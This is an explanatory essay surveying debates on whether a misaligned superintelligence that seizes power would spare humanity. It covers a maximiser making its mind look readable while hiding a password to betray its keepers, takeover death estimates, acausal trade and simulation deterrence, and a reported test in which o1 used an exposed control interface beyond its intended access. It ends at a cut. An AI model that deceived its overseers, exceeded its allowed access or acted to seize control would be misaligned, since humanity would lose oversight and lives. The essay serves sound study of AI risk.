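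An AI that intended to give humanity a share of the universe would want the humans overseeing it to know this, so it would make its mind easy for them to read. But an AI that planned to betray them would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to read, since it would keep everything. Soares describes how a maximiser might do this without losing its reputation elsewhere. It adds a few obscure parts to its mind and hides a password in them. The humans see a mind that they mostly understand and that looks trustworthy. An alien superintelligence finds the password and learns from it that the maximiser cooperates only with those able to find it. The maximiser can then betray the humans and still trade with the alien. Soares admits that some aliens might refuse to deal with a mind that had such parts, and he isn't sure how much obscurity would serve the maximiser best.

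### Rivals and the wording of the contract

Keepers who could read the AI's intentions would still need to bargain well. They would have to see how large a share it intended to give and base their decision on that. Otherwise, the AI would have no reason to offer a fair share.

A competing team might also be close behind with a similar AI. Soares thinks this second AI could undercut humanity by asking for less, and that the maximiser might then make its deal with the rival instead. For example, each AI might predict that whichever escaped first would give the other a tenth of the universe. A maximiser whose keepers refused to release it would still get a tenth if its rival escaped, so it would lose less by staying confined.

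Even a maximiser that meant to keep its word would need to know what to do with humanity's half. Soares simplifies this by supposing that humans want only diamonds. Even then, an English description of a diamond leaves much open to a mind that does not think in English, and the AI might build something that fitted the description but had almost no value to anyone. A good future is far harder to define. If humans tried to teach the concept with examples labelled "good" and "bad", they would mislabel some bad things that looked good. The AI might then learn to produce whatever humans would label as good, including bad things that look good.

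One reader objected that a superintelligence would know what people had meant, and another suggested that it could promise to find out later. It probably would know, but the maximiser makes more paperclips under any reading of the contract that lets it give up less. Its keepers therefore need to confirm, before they release it, that it has committed itself to the reading they intended. They could make this easier by asking for less. For example, they might ask it to leave the people now alive in control of one galaxy and never interfere with them, although "control" and "interfere" would still need definitions.

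### Whether people who could verify the deal would need it

Soares concludes that anyone able to check all this could do better than trade, or in his words, "Those who can deal with devils, don't need to". They could keep the AI suspended on a disk unless it wrote the program for a new AI that they could verify would devote 99.9% of the universe to human values and 0.1% to paperclips. If the AI refused, they could leave it on the disk and try a different one.

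Checking something can be much easier than making it. A computer can confirm the factors of a huge number in an instant even if finding them would have taken it centuries, and one reader suggested that humans might similarly recognise friendly code they could never have written. But this does not favour the trade over Soares's alternative, in which the captive AI writes the code and humans only have to check it. To trade for half the universe, humans would need to confirm both that the AI will keep its promise and that the promise describes something good, which is already most of what they would need to confirm about a friendly AI.

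The claim is less convincing for modest promises. Suppose humans could verify that an AI would leave one galaxy alone, but not that it would pursue human values. They could not build the friendly AI that Soares describes, and a deal for one galaxy might be the best they could get. Soares is unsure whether humans could learn enough about an alien mind to trade with it before they had learned enough to build an aligned one, though he would mostly bet against it.

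### Eighty coin tosses for a star

The condition for a maximiser to share is much easier to meet if it has to give up only a little. By the formula above, it would give up one star system, which Soares puts at 10^-24 of the universe, if betrayal reduced its chance of release by even one part in 10^24. Human inspection would surely seem to make a bigger difference than that, since humans are at least slightly more likely to approve of a friendly AI than an unfriendly one.

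Soares answers that a maximiser deciding whether to give humanity a share would consider whether its keepers could tell from its code if it would do so or betray them, and whether they acted on what they saw. The maximiser doesn't care whether humans can tell some friendly AIs from some unfriendly ones. If the keepers were looking in the wrong place, it may be able to establish that with extreme confidence by reviewing what they examined, noting that they missed the password, and scanning their brains.

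He estimates that the maximiser would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses. The exact figure is slightly higher, at about 80, because a fair coin lands heads 80 times in a row about once in 10^24 attempts. If the maximiser starts with even odds on whether its keepers were checking, and then makes 80 independent observations that are each twice as likely if they were not, it ends with odds of about 10^24 to 1 that they were not. It would need less evidence if the share were larger, because it would gain more by keeping it.

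| Share that the maximiser would refuse to pay | Coin tosses of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| One half | 1 |
| One millionth | 20 |
| One galaxy (5 × 10^-11) | 34 |
| One trillionth | 40 |
| One star, if there are 2 × 10^21 | 71 |
| One star system by Soares's estimate (10^-24) | 80 |

The maximiser can use this evidence without breaking a commitment. From the start, it can follow a policy of giving humanity a share if its keepers looked in the right place and betraying them if they did not. Keepers who looked in the wrong place would never notice the part about betraying them.

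The weak point is the word "independent", because some doubts would affect every observation at once, such as whether somebody had altered the maximiser's memory or whether it had misunderstood how humans make decisions. If it thought there was one chance in a billion that such a mistake concealed keepers who had really been checking, more observations of the same kind would not lower that chance, and it should give up a trillionth but not a millionth. But a mistake could also mean that the keepers were more likely to release a traitor, so the maximiser would give up a share only if the first kind of mistake seemed likelier by enough to justify the loss.

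Gathering the evidence also takes resources. Soares imagines a superintelligence that uses resources on the scale of a star to study how humans work. It would gain nothing by using up a star to avoid giving one away. If it were avoiding giving away a galaxy, the resources used would be trivial by comparison, and scanning some brains should take far less than a star anyway.

Soares also considers an AI whose goal is satiable, so that the last star system is worth little to it. He agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He allows that his numbers might be wrong somewhere and that humanity might get a few kilograms of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), but he guesses that humanity would get nothing.

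### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system offers them so much else. The sunlight Earth needs would be no larger a share of the energy an AI could collect than $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune, but Arnault still has no reason to send anyone $77.

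Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Arnault only to argue that being rich does not make people spend money on things they don't want. Readers pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in question. But even if he gave away his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he might spend $77 on. A pure maximiser has no charitable aims, so Arnault's donations don't count against the argument in its case.

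If an AI did want people to live, it could support them with a tiny share of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

To spare Earth, the maximiser might also have to give up more than sunlight. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious competitor. Killing those people could take fewer resources than guarding against that for ever.

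### Comparative advantage

Perhaps humans could buy the sunlight by working for it. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. For Arnault to buy it, the cookie must be worth more than $77 to him, and he must be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere.

David Ricardo's economic law of comparative advantage seems to suggest a better outcome for humanity. It states that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is more productive at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

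| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five.

The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will survive and keep their land. If Freedonia could save two hours by seizing that land, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky's own example is horses. Once people had cars, they could send horses to glue factories, because a horse's work was not always worth the hay it ate.

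*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with him but explains the point more clearly. Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency, so his model applies only if each side can choose to be left alone, which horses never could. The law of comparative advantage correctly implies that Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but it does not rule out that taking the land would make them richer still. The two peoples did trade widely, in furs and deerskins for example, as a reader of *Comparative advantage and AI* notes, but this did not stop the Europeans from taking the land.

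According to the discussion beneath the essay on horses, the number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to about 6.65 million, apparently because people enjoy riding them. So horses survived because of human affection, which a maximiser does not have.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with humans if they already have guarantees that protect them, but gives them no extra security without such guarantees. The essay says the comparison with nations is misleading because most of a nation's value lies in its population and infrastructure, which an invader would find slow and costly to replace. A maximiser that can build better workers from the same atoms doesn't have this problem.

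Another objection is that trade usually fails because the parties cannot coordinate, rather than because one is much stronger. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one reader imagines offering mosquitoes a steady supply of stored blood if they stop biting people. Both species would gain, and supplying the blood might take fewer resources than exterminating every mosquito. The reader's deal is impossible only because mosquitoes cannot understand or keep an agreement. On this view, a superintelligence able to make agreements with humans might need fewer resources to trade with them than to kill them.

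The objection is right that a great difference in power does not by itself rule out trade. But people want mosquitoes to stop doing something, whereas the maximiser wants the matter and energy that humans use. Killing humans would take effort only once, and the maximiser would then have those resources permanently. To be worth keeping, humans would need to produce more paperclips than anything else that could run on the same resources.

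Humans might also trade with the maximiser and still starve. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that the theory does not show how the two sides will divide the gains, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that wages may fall below what people want or need. If a machine could do someone's job on 20 watts, the maximiser would lose by paying that person enough to feed a body that uses 100 watts. The economist Noah Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that humans will keep their jobs, concedes in a passage quoted in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, but a maximiser that had taken control would not answer to any government. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a critic argues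 that this more hopeful view really rests on doubts about how capable and cheap AI will become. Those doubts may be reasonable about the next few years, but they don't apply to a maximiser that can already rebuild the solar system.

### Why an AI would want all the sunlight

Yudkowsky argues that companies would not settle for a less ambitious AI, which might take a few gigawatts and stop. If a company's AI ran away to live in the woods with a 1-kilowatt solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If many superintelligences exist, one that tries to take all the sunlight is enough to leave humanity with none.

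He also expects that training AIs on harder problems will make them more persistent. His example is a computer security exercise that OpenAI gave its 2024 model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. o1 scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. He sees the same persistence in the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn because the search that wins its games also saves its pawns. Someone could write a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning, but it would not be any simpler.

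Both cases show persistence in tasks with a definite end, which is weaker evidence about an AI that has already finished its task. Yudkowsky has two further arguments about such an AI. First, an AI that wanted only a modest result could build a maximiser, since a maximiser would achieve that result too. Second, training might produce an AI with a hundred different wants, and more energy could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better. The first argument shows that an AI with modest aims might build a maximiser, but not that it would. The second is more persuasive, though one of the hundred wants might concern humans.

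### Half the universe or a trillionth

One reader objected that Soares argues mostly about a half share of the universe, when the people he is answering hope for between a millionth and a trillionth. Eden, for one, had asked for no more than that in a tweet. Soares discusses small shares near the end of the essay, but most of his argument concerns the half share.

The size of the share matters for some of his points. To protect half the universe, aliens who disapproved of betrayal would have to offer the maximiser more than 10 billion galaxies' worth of paperclips, but to protect a billionth they would have to offer only about twenty. If the maximiser had to give up only a trillionth, a rival AI that asked for less could save it at most that trillionth. Other points hold at any size. Keepers who would release a traitor as readily as an honest AI give an AI no reason to be honest, and a promise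 written in English is as ambiguous for one galaxy as for a billion.

The coin-toss argument is Soares's direct answer on small shares, and a good one if the keepers did look in the wrong place. But it applies only when humans bargain for their share by controlling the AI's release. People who expect a small share mostly expect it to come from an AI that cares slightly about humans, or from someone elsewhere who trades for it on their behalf. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely, but he defends this elsewhere. *The Sun is big* does not settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky wrote it to refute the claim that the size of the solar system would protect humans from an AI that did not care about them.

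Soares's conclusion is also weaker than the word "nothing" suggests. In the discussion of his essay, he says he is claiming that an unfriendly AI would destroy almost all of the reachable universe's value, with approximately none of it going to nice things, not that humanity would get no nice things at all. One galaxy is 5 parts in 100 billion, which is approximately none, so Soares's claim about the universe and Eden's claim about the galaxy could both be true if humanity ended up with a single galaxy.

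## The view that slight concern for humans would secure a small share

AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt think it fairly likely that one of an AI's many wants would concern humans, and that even an extremely weak want of this kind could keep humanity alive. Christiano argued this with Soares in 2023, in the comments on one of Soares's essays. Greenblatt developed the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which estimates how many people would die if AIs seized power.

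Both men accept that an AI with full control and no reason to spare humans would kill them. They doubt that real AIs will be so single-minded, and they stress how little an AI would lose by sparing people. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, another essay by Soares, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Most of that gain would come from saving time, because an AI that kept Earth habitable would have to build its industry more slowly. He expects the delay to be closer to a month than a year. By Ord's figure, each year of delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so a month would lose one part in 60 billion.

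### Pseudokindness

Christiano uses the word "kindness" for concern about whatever weak agents exist. Soares thinks that word has too many other associations and says "pseudokindness" instead. An agent is pseudokind to the extent that it spends resources helping weaker agents get what they themselves want. A micro-pseudokind agent spends a millionth of its resources this way, and a pico-pseudokind agent spends a trillionth.

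A pseudokind AI need not share human values. It could be indifferent to music, friendship and children, and fill every other galaxy with paperclips, as long as it left people the means to pursue what they value. Christiano gives the example of cows. People have some preferences about how cows look, but many also care slightly whether the cows get what cows want. In this report's terms, pseudokindness is a cooperative utility function that gives weight only to weaker agents that already exist.

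### Why training might produce some

Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano estimates that they would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to weak agents. A millionth of world output, which is roughly $100 trillion a year, is $100 million. He therefore finds it odd to be 90% confident that an AI would give humans less than a trillionth of its resources, a million times less than a millionth.

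Christiano adds that messy preferences make some concern for humans more likely. Suppose an AI ends up with a thousand motives, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. If the motives are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If either all of them are kind or none are, it is 0.1%. Christiano expects enough independence to matter, and sees almost no pressure in training against a motive so weak that it rarely changes what the AI does.

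Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents. Early humans, for example, had to trade favours, could not tell precisely who was related to whom, and understood other people through empathy. By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky gives aliens perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and machine-trained AIs almost none. Christiano replies that ten separate causes of kindness make it look common, because another species would have its own ten and the effects would tend to average out. AIs have their own causes too, since developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for treating people well.

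Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* against the idea that such training naturally leaves an AI with compassion. One reader of that essay accepted that kindness would not appear by default but thought that training could still lead towards it. Christiano concedes to the sceptics that evolution shaped human motives while humans were not very clever, whereas developers go on training an AI as it becomes clever enough to do without kindness. But he thinks this continued training would remove kindness only if being kind made the AI do worse in training.

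Critics of Christiano's view cite how people treat animals. One points out that humans spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. Another, who loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, would not mind a future without chickens. Christiano replies to the first that people kill cows because they gain something substantial by it, whereas an AI would gain about a billionth. His answer to the second is weaker, because a person can be kind to chickens without wanting any to exist.

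### From a small weight to a small share

Whether slight concern is enough depends on its mathematical form. Let *x* be humanity's share of the universe and *w* the weight that the AI gives to human interests. The AI chooses *x* to maximise

*U*(*x*) = (1 − *x*) + *w* × *f*(*x*)

where the first term is the value of its own share and *f* describes how it values humanity's. A pure maximiser has a *w* of zero.

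If *f*(*x*) = *x*, the total is 1 − (1 − *w*)*x*. The AI loses one unit of value for each unit it hands over and gets back only *w*, so the best *x* is zero whenever *w* is below 1. An AI with a weight of 0.99 therefore hands over nothing, as does one with a weight of a trillionth.

If *f*(*x*) = ln *x*, the total changes at the rate −1 + *w*/*x* as humanity's share *x* grows, so it is greatest when *x* = *w*. A weight of a trillionth therefore secures a trillionth of the universe, or two billion stars by the estimate used earlier.

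Using a logarithm builds in much of the conclusion, though. It falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, so an AI with this utility function would regard leaving humanity nothing as infinitely bad. A milder version is *f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*/*k*), which is zero when humanity gets nothing and starts to flatten at around a share of *k*. The best *x* is now *w* − *k* if *w* is larger than *k*, and zero otherwise. A weight of a trillionth therefore still secures almost exactly a trillionth if *k* is one star's share, but secures nothing if *k* is one galaxy's share.

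An AI might also care only whether people survive, so that *f* is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. It will then keep them alive if *w* is larger than the fraction of the universe it loses by doing so, but it will give them nothing more.

| How the AI values humanity's share | Weight of one trillionth | Weight of one billionth | Weight of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing | nothing | nothing |
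| Logarithmic | one trillionth | one billionth (20 galaxies) | one half |
| Logarithmic, flattening at one galaxy's share | nothing | 19 galaxies | almost one half |
| Survival only, at the price of a year's delay | nothing | survival | survival |

In each smooth case, humanity gets something only if the AI values giving humans the first small piece of the universe more than keeping it.

### The flower under the parking lot

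In the discussion of *Book review* by cousin it (2024), a LessWrong post about a novel, a reader objected to pseudokindness on the grounds that someone can give a millionth of their concern to a flower and still pave it over, if they give more than a millionth to having a parking lot there. This is the linear case, in which the flower and the parking lot need the same ground and the stronger preference determines how all of it is used.

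One of Greenblatt's readers made the same point with an analogy to buying fruit. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than making apples 1% of the purchase. Likewise, an AI that had to give up a galaxy to spare Earth would keep the galaxy if it preferred using it to sparing Earth.

Greenblatt replied in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that by slight caring he means the AI would devote a billionth to a trillionth of its resources to humans, however much it turned out to have. He contrasts this with a preference of fixed size, which would secure humans a smaller fraction as the available universe gets larger.

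Another reader imagines an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills, gains 10 points from a star in human hands, and gains 1,000 from a star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, the value of 8 million stars. The reader suggests that such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people. But delay loses about three galaxies a year, or 300 billion stars, so the AI would lose 8 million stars in about 14 minutes. It would kill everyone rather than wait a month. Even if it could spare people without delay, it would never give them a star to expand into, because it gains a hundred times more from using each star itself.

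The kind of concern Greenblatt describes is easy to find in humans. He notes that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to obtain one more galaxy. His critic thinks this comes from human insensitivity to large numbers, which would handicap a superintelligence if it affected all of its thinking. The critic accepts that proportional concern makes sense for a parliament of competing motives.

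The parliament model gives the result Christiano wants without an infinite penalty for extinction. Suppose a fraction *w* of an AI's motives favour humans, and the AI's decisions are modelled as a bargain in which each group of motives has influence in proportion to its number. A version of the Nash rule weighted by influence maximises *x*^*w* × (1 − *x*)^(1 − *w*), where *x* is the share of the universe allotted to the motives that favour humans. The maximum is at *x* = *w*, so a trillionth of the motives would be allotted a trillionth of the universe. This requires the weak motives to keep their influence while the AI works out what it wants. Another reader of Greenblatt's post gives even odds that the strongest motive would take over completely.

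An AI might also show concern in a quick choice but fail to act on it in a long project. Greenblatt's first critic imagines a model that decides what to do with each of 20 billion galaxies. If it chooses "a preserved Earth" 1% of the time, in a single step, it devotes 200 million galaxies to preserved Earths. But if preserving an Earth takes ten steps, and the model has only a 1% chance of continuing at each one, its chance of finishing is 10^-20 for each galaxy. It would almost certainly finish none.

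The flower objection is therefore right about any AI with linear aims that cares only about the final arrangement of matter. Greenblatt agrees that such an AI would have no reason to favour humans just because they were using the matter first. His case depends on AIs having some other structure of motives, such as a parliament or a reluctance to kill that is separate from their plans for the stars, and nobody knows how likely that is.

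### Concern for the wrong thing

Soares accepts that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubts that it would choose the right way. If it granted wishes, for example, only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. It could act on what people say they want, on what their behaviour suggests they want, or on their coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Soares thinks that only the last would reliably go well, and that it is one narrow possibility among many.

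Soares also denies that humans are pseudokind in the required sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for $5, he might do it, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping the fish develop into beings that understood friendship. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it friendship rather than fulfil its desires. An AI could have an equally firm idea of how humans ought to develop. It would then use its trillionth to carry out that idea, and might turn people into something they would never have agreed to become. He guesses that most versions of concern wouldn't even leave people alive.

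Christiano thinks ordinary decency is much less demanding. If people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the help, most people try something else. He asks Soares to imagine a weaker species that can talk and is waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will leave them a trillionth of the universe, while another is certain the humans will impose a transformation as bad as murder. Christiano thinks the second is being unreasonable. Attempts to respect someone's preferences usually include some respect for their autonomy, and an AI doesn't need a full theory of human volition to see that people object to being killed. Another participant adds that a helper afraid of doing harm can leave the weaker party alone.

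Soares replies that the harm could come through steps that people accept one at a time. He says that some teenagers would make their opinions permanent if they could, and would be worse off for ever. The exchange persuaded him to put at least a one in a thousand chance on an unfriendly AI keeping existing humans and warping them in some direction it preferred. Christiano is more convincing about outright killing, because nearly every reading of human preferences includes staying alive. Soares's worry about gradual change is harder to answer. An AI could avoid this harm by leaving people alone only if they would not make the same mistakes on their own.

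A misaligned AI could also pick up weak motives that are worse for humans than indifference. One critic suggests that if it can inherit a trillionth of human kindness, it might also inherit a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power or of an enemy's suffering. Another participant mentions a desire for justice, which could lead to punishment. Christiano says he disputes only the claim that an AI would care too little about humans either way to keep them around, and he agrees that it might care about them in ways they would hate. The critic thinks a quick death might be preferable to that.

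### Whether small concerns would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expects kindness to disappear as an AI thinks its values through. He argues that an AI that cares about minds has no obvious reason to favour existing ones over the far larger number it could create. It might prefer some idealised human and regard real people as poor copies. Habryka thinks he too would end up giving no special weight to existing creatures. Christiano doubts that humans in general would lose 99% of their concern on reflection. Another participant argues that an AI with any kindness would foresee this loss of kindness, dislike it, and steer its reflection to avoid it. Habryka replies that the process would feel reasonable to the AI, just as people who reason their way to moral views he finds horrifying are not horrified themselves.

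Competition is a separate threat. If many AIs build successors, those that take resources fastest will own the most, and concern for humans does not help with that. Spending a trillionth of its resources on humans would not by itself put an AI at risk, because an AI that grew a trillionth more slowly than its rivals would hardly fall behind even after thousands of generations. The danger is at the start, when Earth is most of what the AIs have. If an AI's industry doubles every month, a month's delay to protect people leaves it half the size of a rival that didn't wait. An AI without rivals would lose only one part in 60 billion of the universe by waiting that month.

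A weak concern for humans could survive competition between AIs in three ways. One AI might get so far ahead that it has no serious competitors. The AIs might learn to make binding agreements early enough to stop the race. Or a patient AI might compete as ruthlessly as the others and act on its concern only once it was secure. By then the people it cared about could be dead, and it could restore them only if it had stored enough information about them.

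### What today's models can show

The argument is now about large language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing and are then trained to be helpful and avoid harm. Some of Christiano's defenders think the first AI able to take over will probably come from this process, and that this makes it more likely to be slightly kind than a mind picked at random. Others answer that human writing also contains cruelty, and that later training on goals such as making money could reward an AI for ignoring everyone else's interests.

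A model's good behaviour is only weak evidence of what it would do with a universe. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating alignment as a single scale in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons to act nicely that would not lead it to give people anything later.

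Tests also cannot measure concern as weak as the argument requires. Suppose researchers gave a model a thousand chances to sacrifice something for a weaker party and it never took one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the rate at which it would make such sacrifices could still be as high as about three in a thousand, which is three billion times one in a trillion. A model that did make sacrifices would be more encouraging, but the test would not show whether its concern was proportional or of fixed size, because no test can offer stakes as large as a galaxy. It also would not show whether the concern would survive the AI's later reflection, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test.

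### How many people would die

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His deaths include people whom an AI changes into very different people without their informed consent, but not those who agree to live on as uploads, digital copies of their brains running on computers.

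He considers three causes of death. The first is industrial expansion, in which the AI might boil the oceans or take Earth apart. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own concern or from compensation by other civilisations. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail because the AI was impatient, was racing against others, or neglected such a small priority. That gives a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance that such a motive keeps people alive, which he rounds to 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

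The second cause is an AI that actively wants people dead or drastically changed. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The third is the takeover itself. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. Together the three causes give an extinction risk of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26% and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

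An AI with slight concern for humans might preserve the species but still kill most people, largely because killing them could help it take over. Once the AI is secure, accepting a year's delay to spare people would lose it about 2 × 10^-10 of the universe. But if killing most people beforehand would raise its chance of victory by one percentage point, sparing them would lose an AI with linear aims a hundredth of the universe on average, which is 50 million times as much. Concern strong enough to save the survivors after the takeover could therefore be far too weak to prevent billions of deaths before it. The AI might also keep only some people, in shelters or as uploads. Greenblatt thinks uploads might need only about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and preserving Earth probably less than a billionth.

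In the later discussion he became less optimistic about concern alone. He put the chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to devote more than one part in ten billion of its resources to human survival at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would provide the motive at 75%, if the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill most people to about 35%. On these figures, hope for human survival rests more on trade with outsiders than on the AI's own kindness.

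Christiano's readers still disagree widely. One puts the chance that preferences from training would save humanity at about 1%, arguing that developers who could instil real concern for humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. Another thinks takeovers would tend to kill almost nobody or almost everybody, because people would resist an AI that was about to boil the oceans, which would give it a reason to kill them all. This reader expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover. Christiano himself estimates a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions, and he thinks people should try hard to avoid one whether or not it would.

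### Survival without control

If slight concern did save humanity, people would live on what the AI allowed them and would have no say over the rest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong essay, presents this as the most likely result of building superintelligence. It compares the AI's attitude to that of humans who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would want to protect the octopuses from extinction and suffering if doing so was safe and took almost no effort, but they wouldn't give them half of the Earth.

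In the discussion of the essay, its author suggests that under such an arrangement the AI might set aside some computing power for humanity, use a little more to run their world well, and prevent people from doing harm outside it. People might live entirely inside a simulation, with no direct access to the physical world. The author estimates a 2% chance that humanity obtains a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction, and perhaps a 1% chance of a future warped against people's wishes, which leaves 77% for survival without control. The author concedes that the forecast depends on the AI caring at least slightly about humans, and that the fact that sparing them would take few resources helps only up to a point.

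## The view that civilisations elsewhere would pay for humanity's share

Greenblatt puts more weight on trade than on kindness, but humans who have lost control of their world have nothing left to trade. On this view, civilisations that built a friendly AI and hold a universe of their own would trade on their behalf. They would reward maximisers for sparing their makers, and a maximiser here would spare humanity in the hope of earning the reward.

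These civilisations might be in regions of space too distant to reach. They might also be in other branches of reality, which on one interpretation of quantum physics contain every way history could have gone. Some writers also include worlds that are merely possible.

### Trade without contact

The simplest case of acausal trade involves a friendly AI in one world and a paperclip maximiser in another. The friendly AI wants the humans in the maximiser's world to live, and the maximiser wants paperclips anywhere, including in places it will never see. Neither can send the other a message or check what it has done. But they can still trade if each understands how the other makes decisions. The friendly AI makes paperclips only if it predicts that the maximiser will spare the humans, and the maximiser spares them only if it predicts that the friendly AI will make the paperclips.

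A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why the maximiser might keep its side of the bargain. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, but someone who has seen tails can only lose money by paying. An agent that uses logical decision theory pays anyway, while an agent that considers only the effects of its action keeps the $100. A maximiser that has just taken over a world is in the same position as someone who has seen tails.

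### Nelson's deterrence

Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal was closer to a threat than a trade. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants only to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn Earth into computers to do so. If humanity builds a friendly AI instead, that AI could simulate rogue AIs like this one and shut down any that destroyed their simulated Earth. A real rogue AI would not know whether it was simulated, so it might leave Earth alone.

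Readers later worked out when this would succeed. Suppose the AI has a 99.9% chance of finishing its calculation if it uses Earth and a 99% chance if it doesn't. If it has a probability *p* of being in a simulation, its chance of finishing if it uses Earth falls to 0.999 × (1 − *p*). It does better by sparing Earth if *p* is above about 0.9%. One reader objected that the AI could first alter itself so that it no longer understood such threats. But that would help only if *p* was below the same 0.9%, because the simulators would still shut down every AI that had altered itself in this way.

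The example works because the AI can finish its task, whereas a paperclip maximiser never can. A paperclip maximiser also might not count simulated paperclips as paperclips.

Nelson noted on a blog that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004. In Elga's story, Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender because he cannot tell which of the two he is, though Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga himself would not give in. Nelson later published *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), an updated list of ways the scheme could fail, on the same blog.

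Nelson also proposed that people make an "open promise" before anyone builds a powerful AI. They would ask a later friendly AI to work out which promise it would have been best for them to make, and then to keep it. The promise could use no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources and had to improve humanity's prospects by at least the same proportion, for example by reducing the chance of its destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%.

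### The 2010 exchange

In a 2010 argument with Shulman, Nesov claimed that people without control cannot bargain. Shulman replied that Nelson's scheme requires control only in some of the worlds the AI considers possible. The AI might also treat humans well because benevolent aliens could be modelling its decisions and might reward it.

Nesov accepted this, although he had no formal model. He compared the friendly AIs that humanity might have built to the predictor in counterfactual mugging. A maximiser that cared nothing for humans could still benefit from arranging its world slightly in their favour, because friendly AIs elsewhere would do something for it in return. He added that this was no reason to take more risks with unfriendly AI, because if people built fewer friendly AIs, fewer could return the favour and maximisers would have less reason to spare anyone.

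Wei Dai favoured such trade if it was possible, and suggested that much of humanity's eventual gain might come from trading with much larger universes. But he worried about the enormous number of possible trading partners and asked how they would find one another. Nesov replied that they could trade in bulk, much as people make decisions about the future without picking out each possible outcome. He later withdrew this comparison and no longer thought that trade on this scale was probably feasible, though he still thought it was possible in theory.

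### Bostrom's Hail Mary

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a related idea for people who do not know how to give an AI good values. They could build it to do what superintelligences elsewhere would want, in the hope that some of those came from civilisations that had solved this problem and had values similar to humanity's. He called this the "Hail Mary" approach, after the long, desperate pass in American football. The designers would have to choose this goal before switching the AI on, so the approach cannot help against an AI that already wants only paperclips.

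### Matolcsi's proposal

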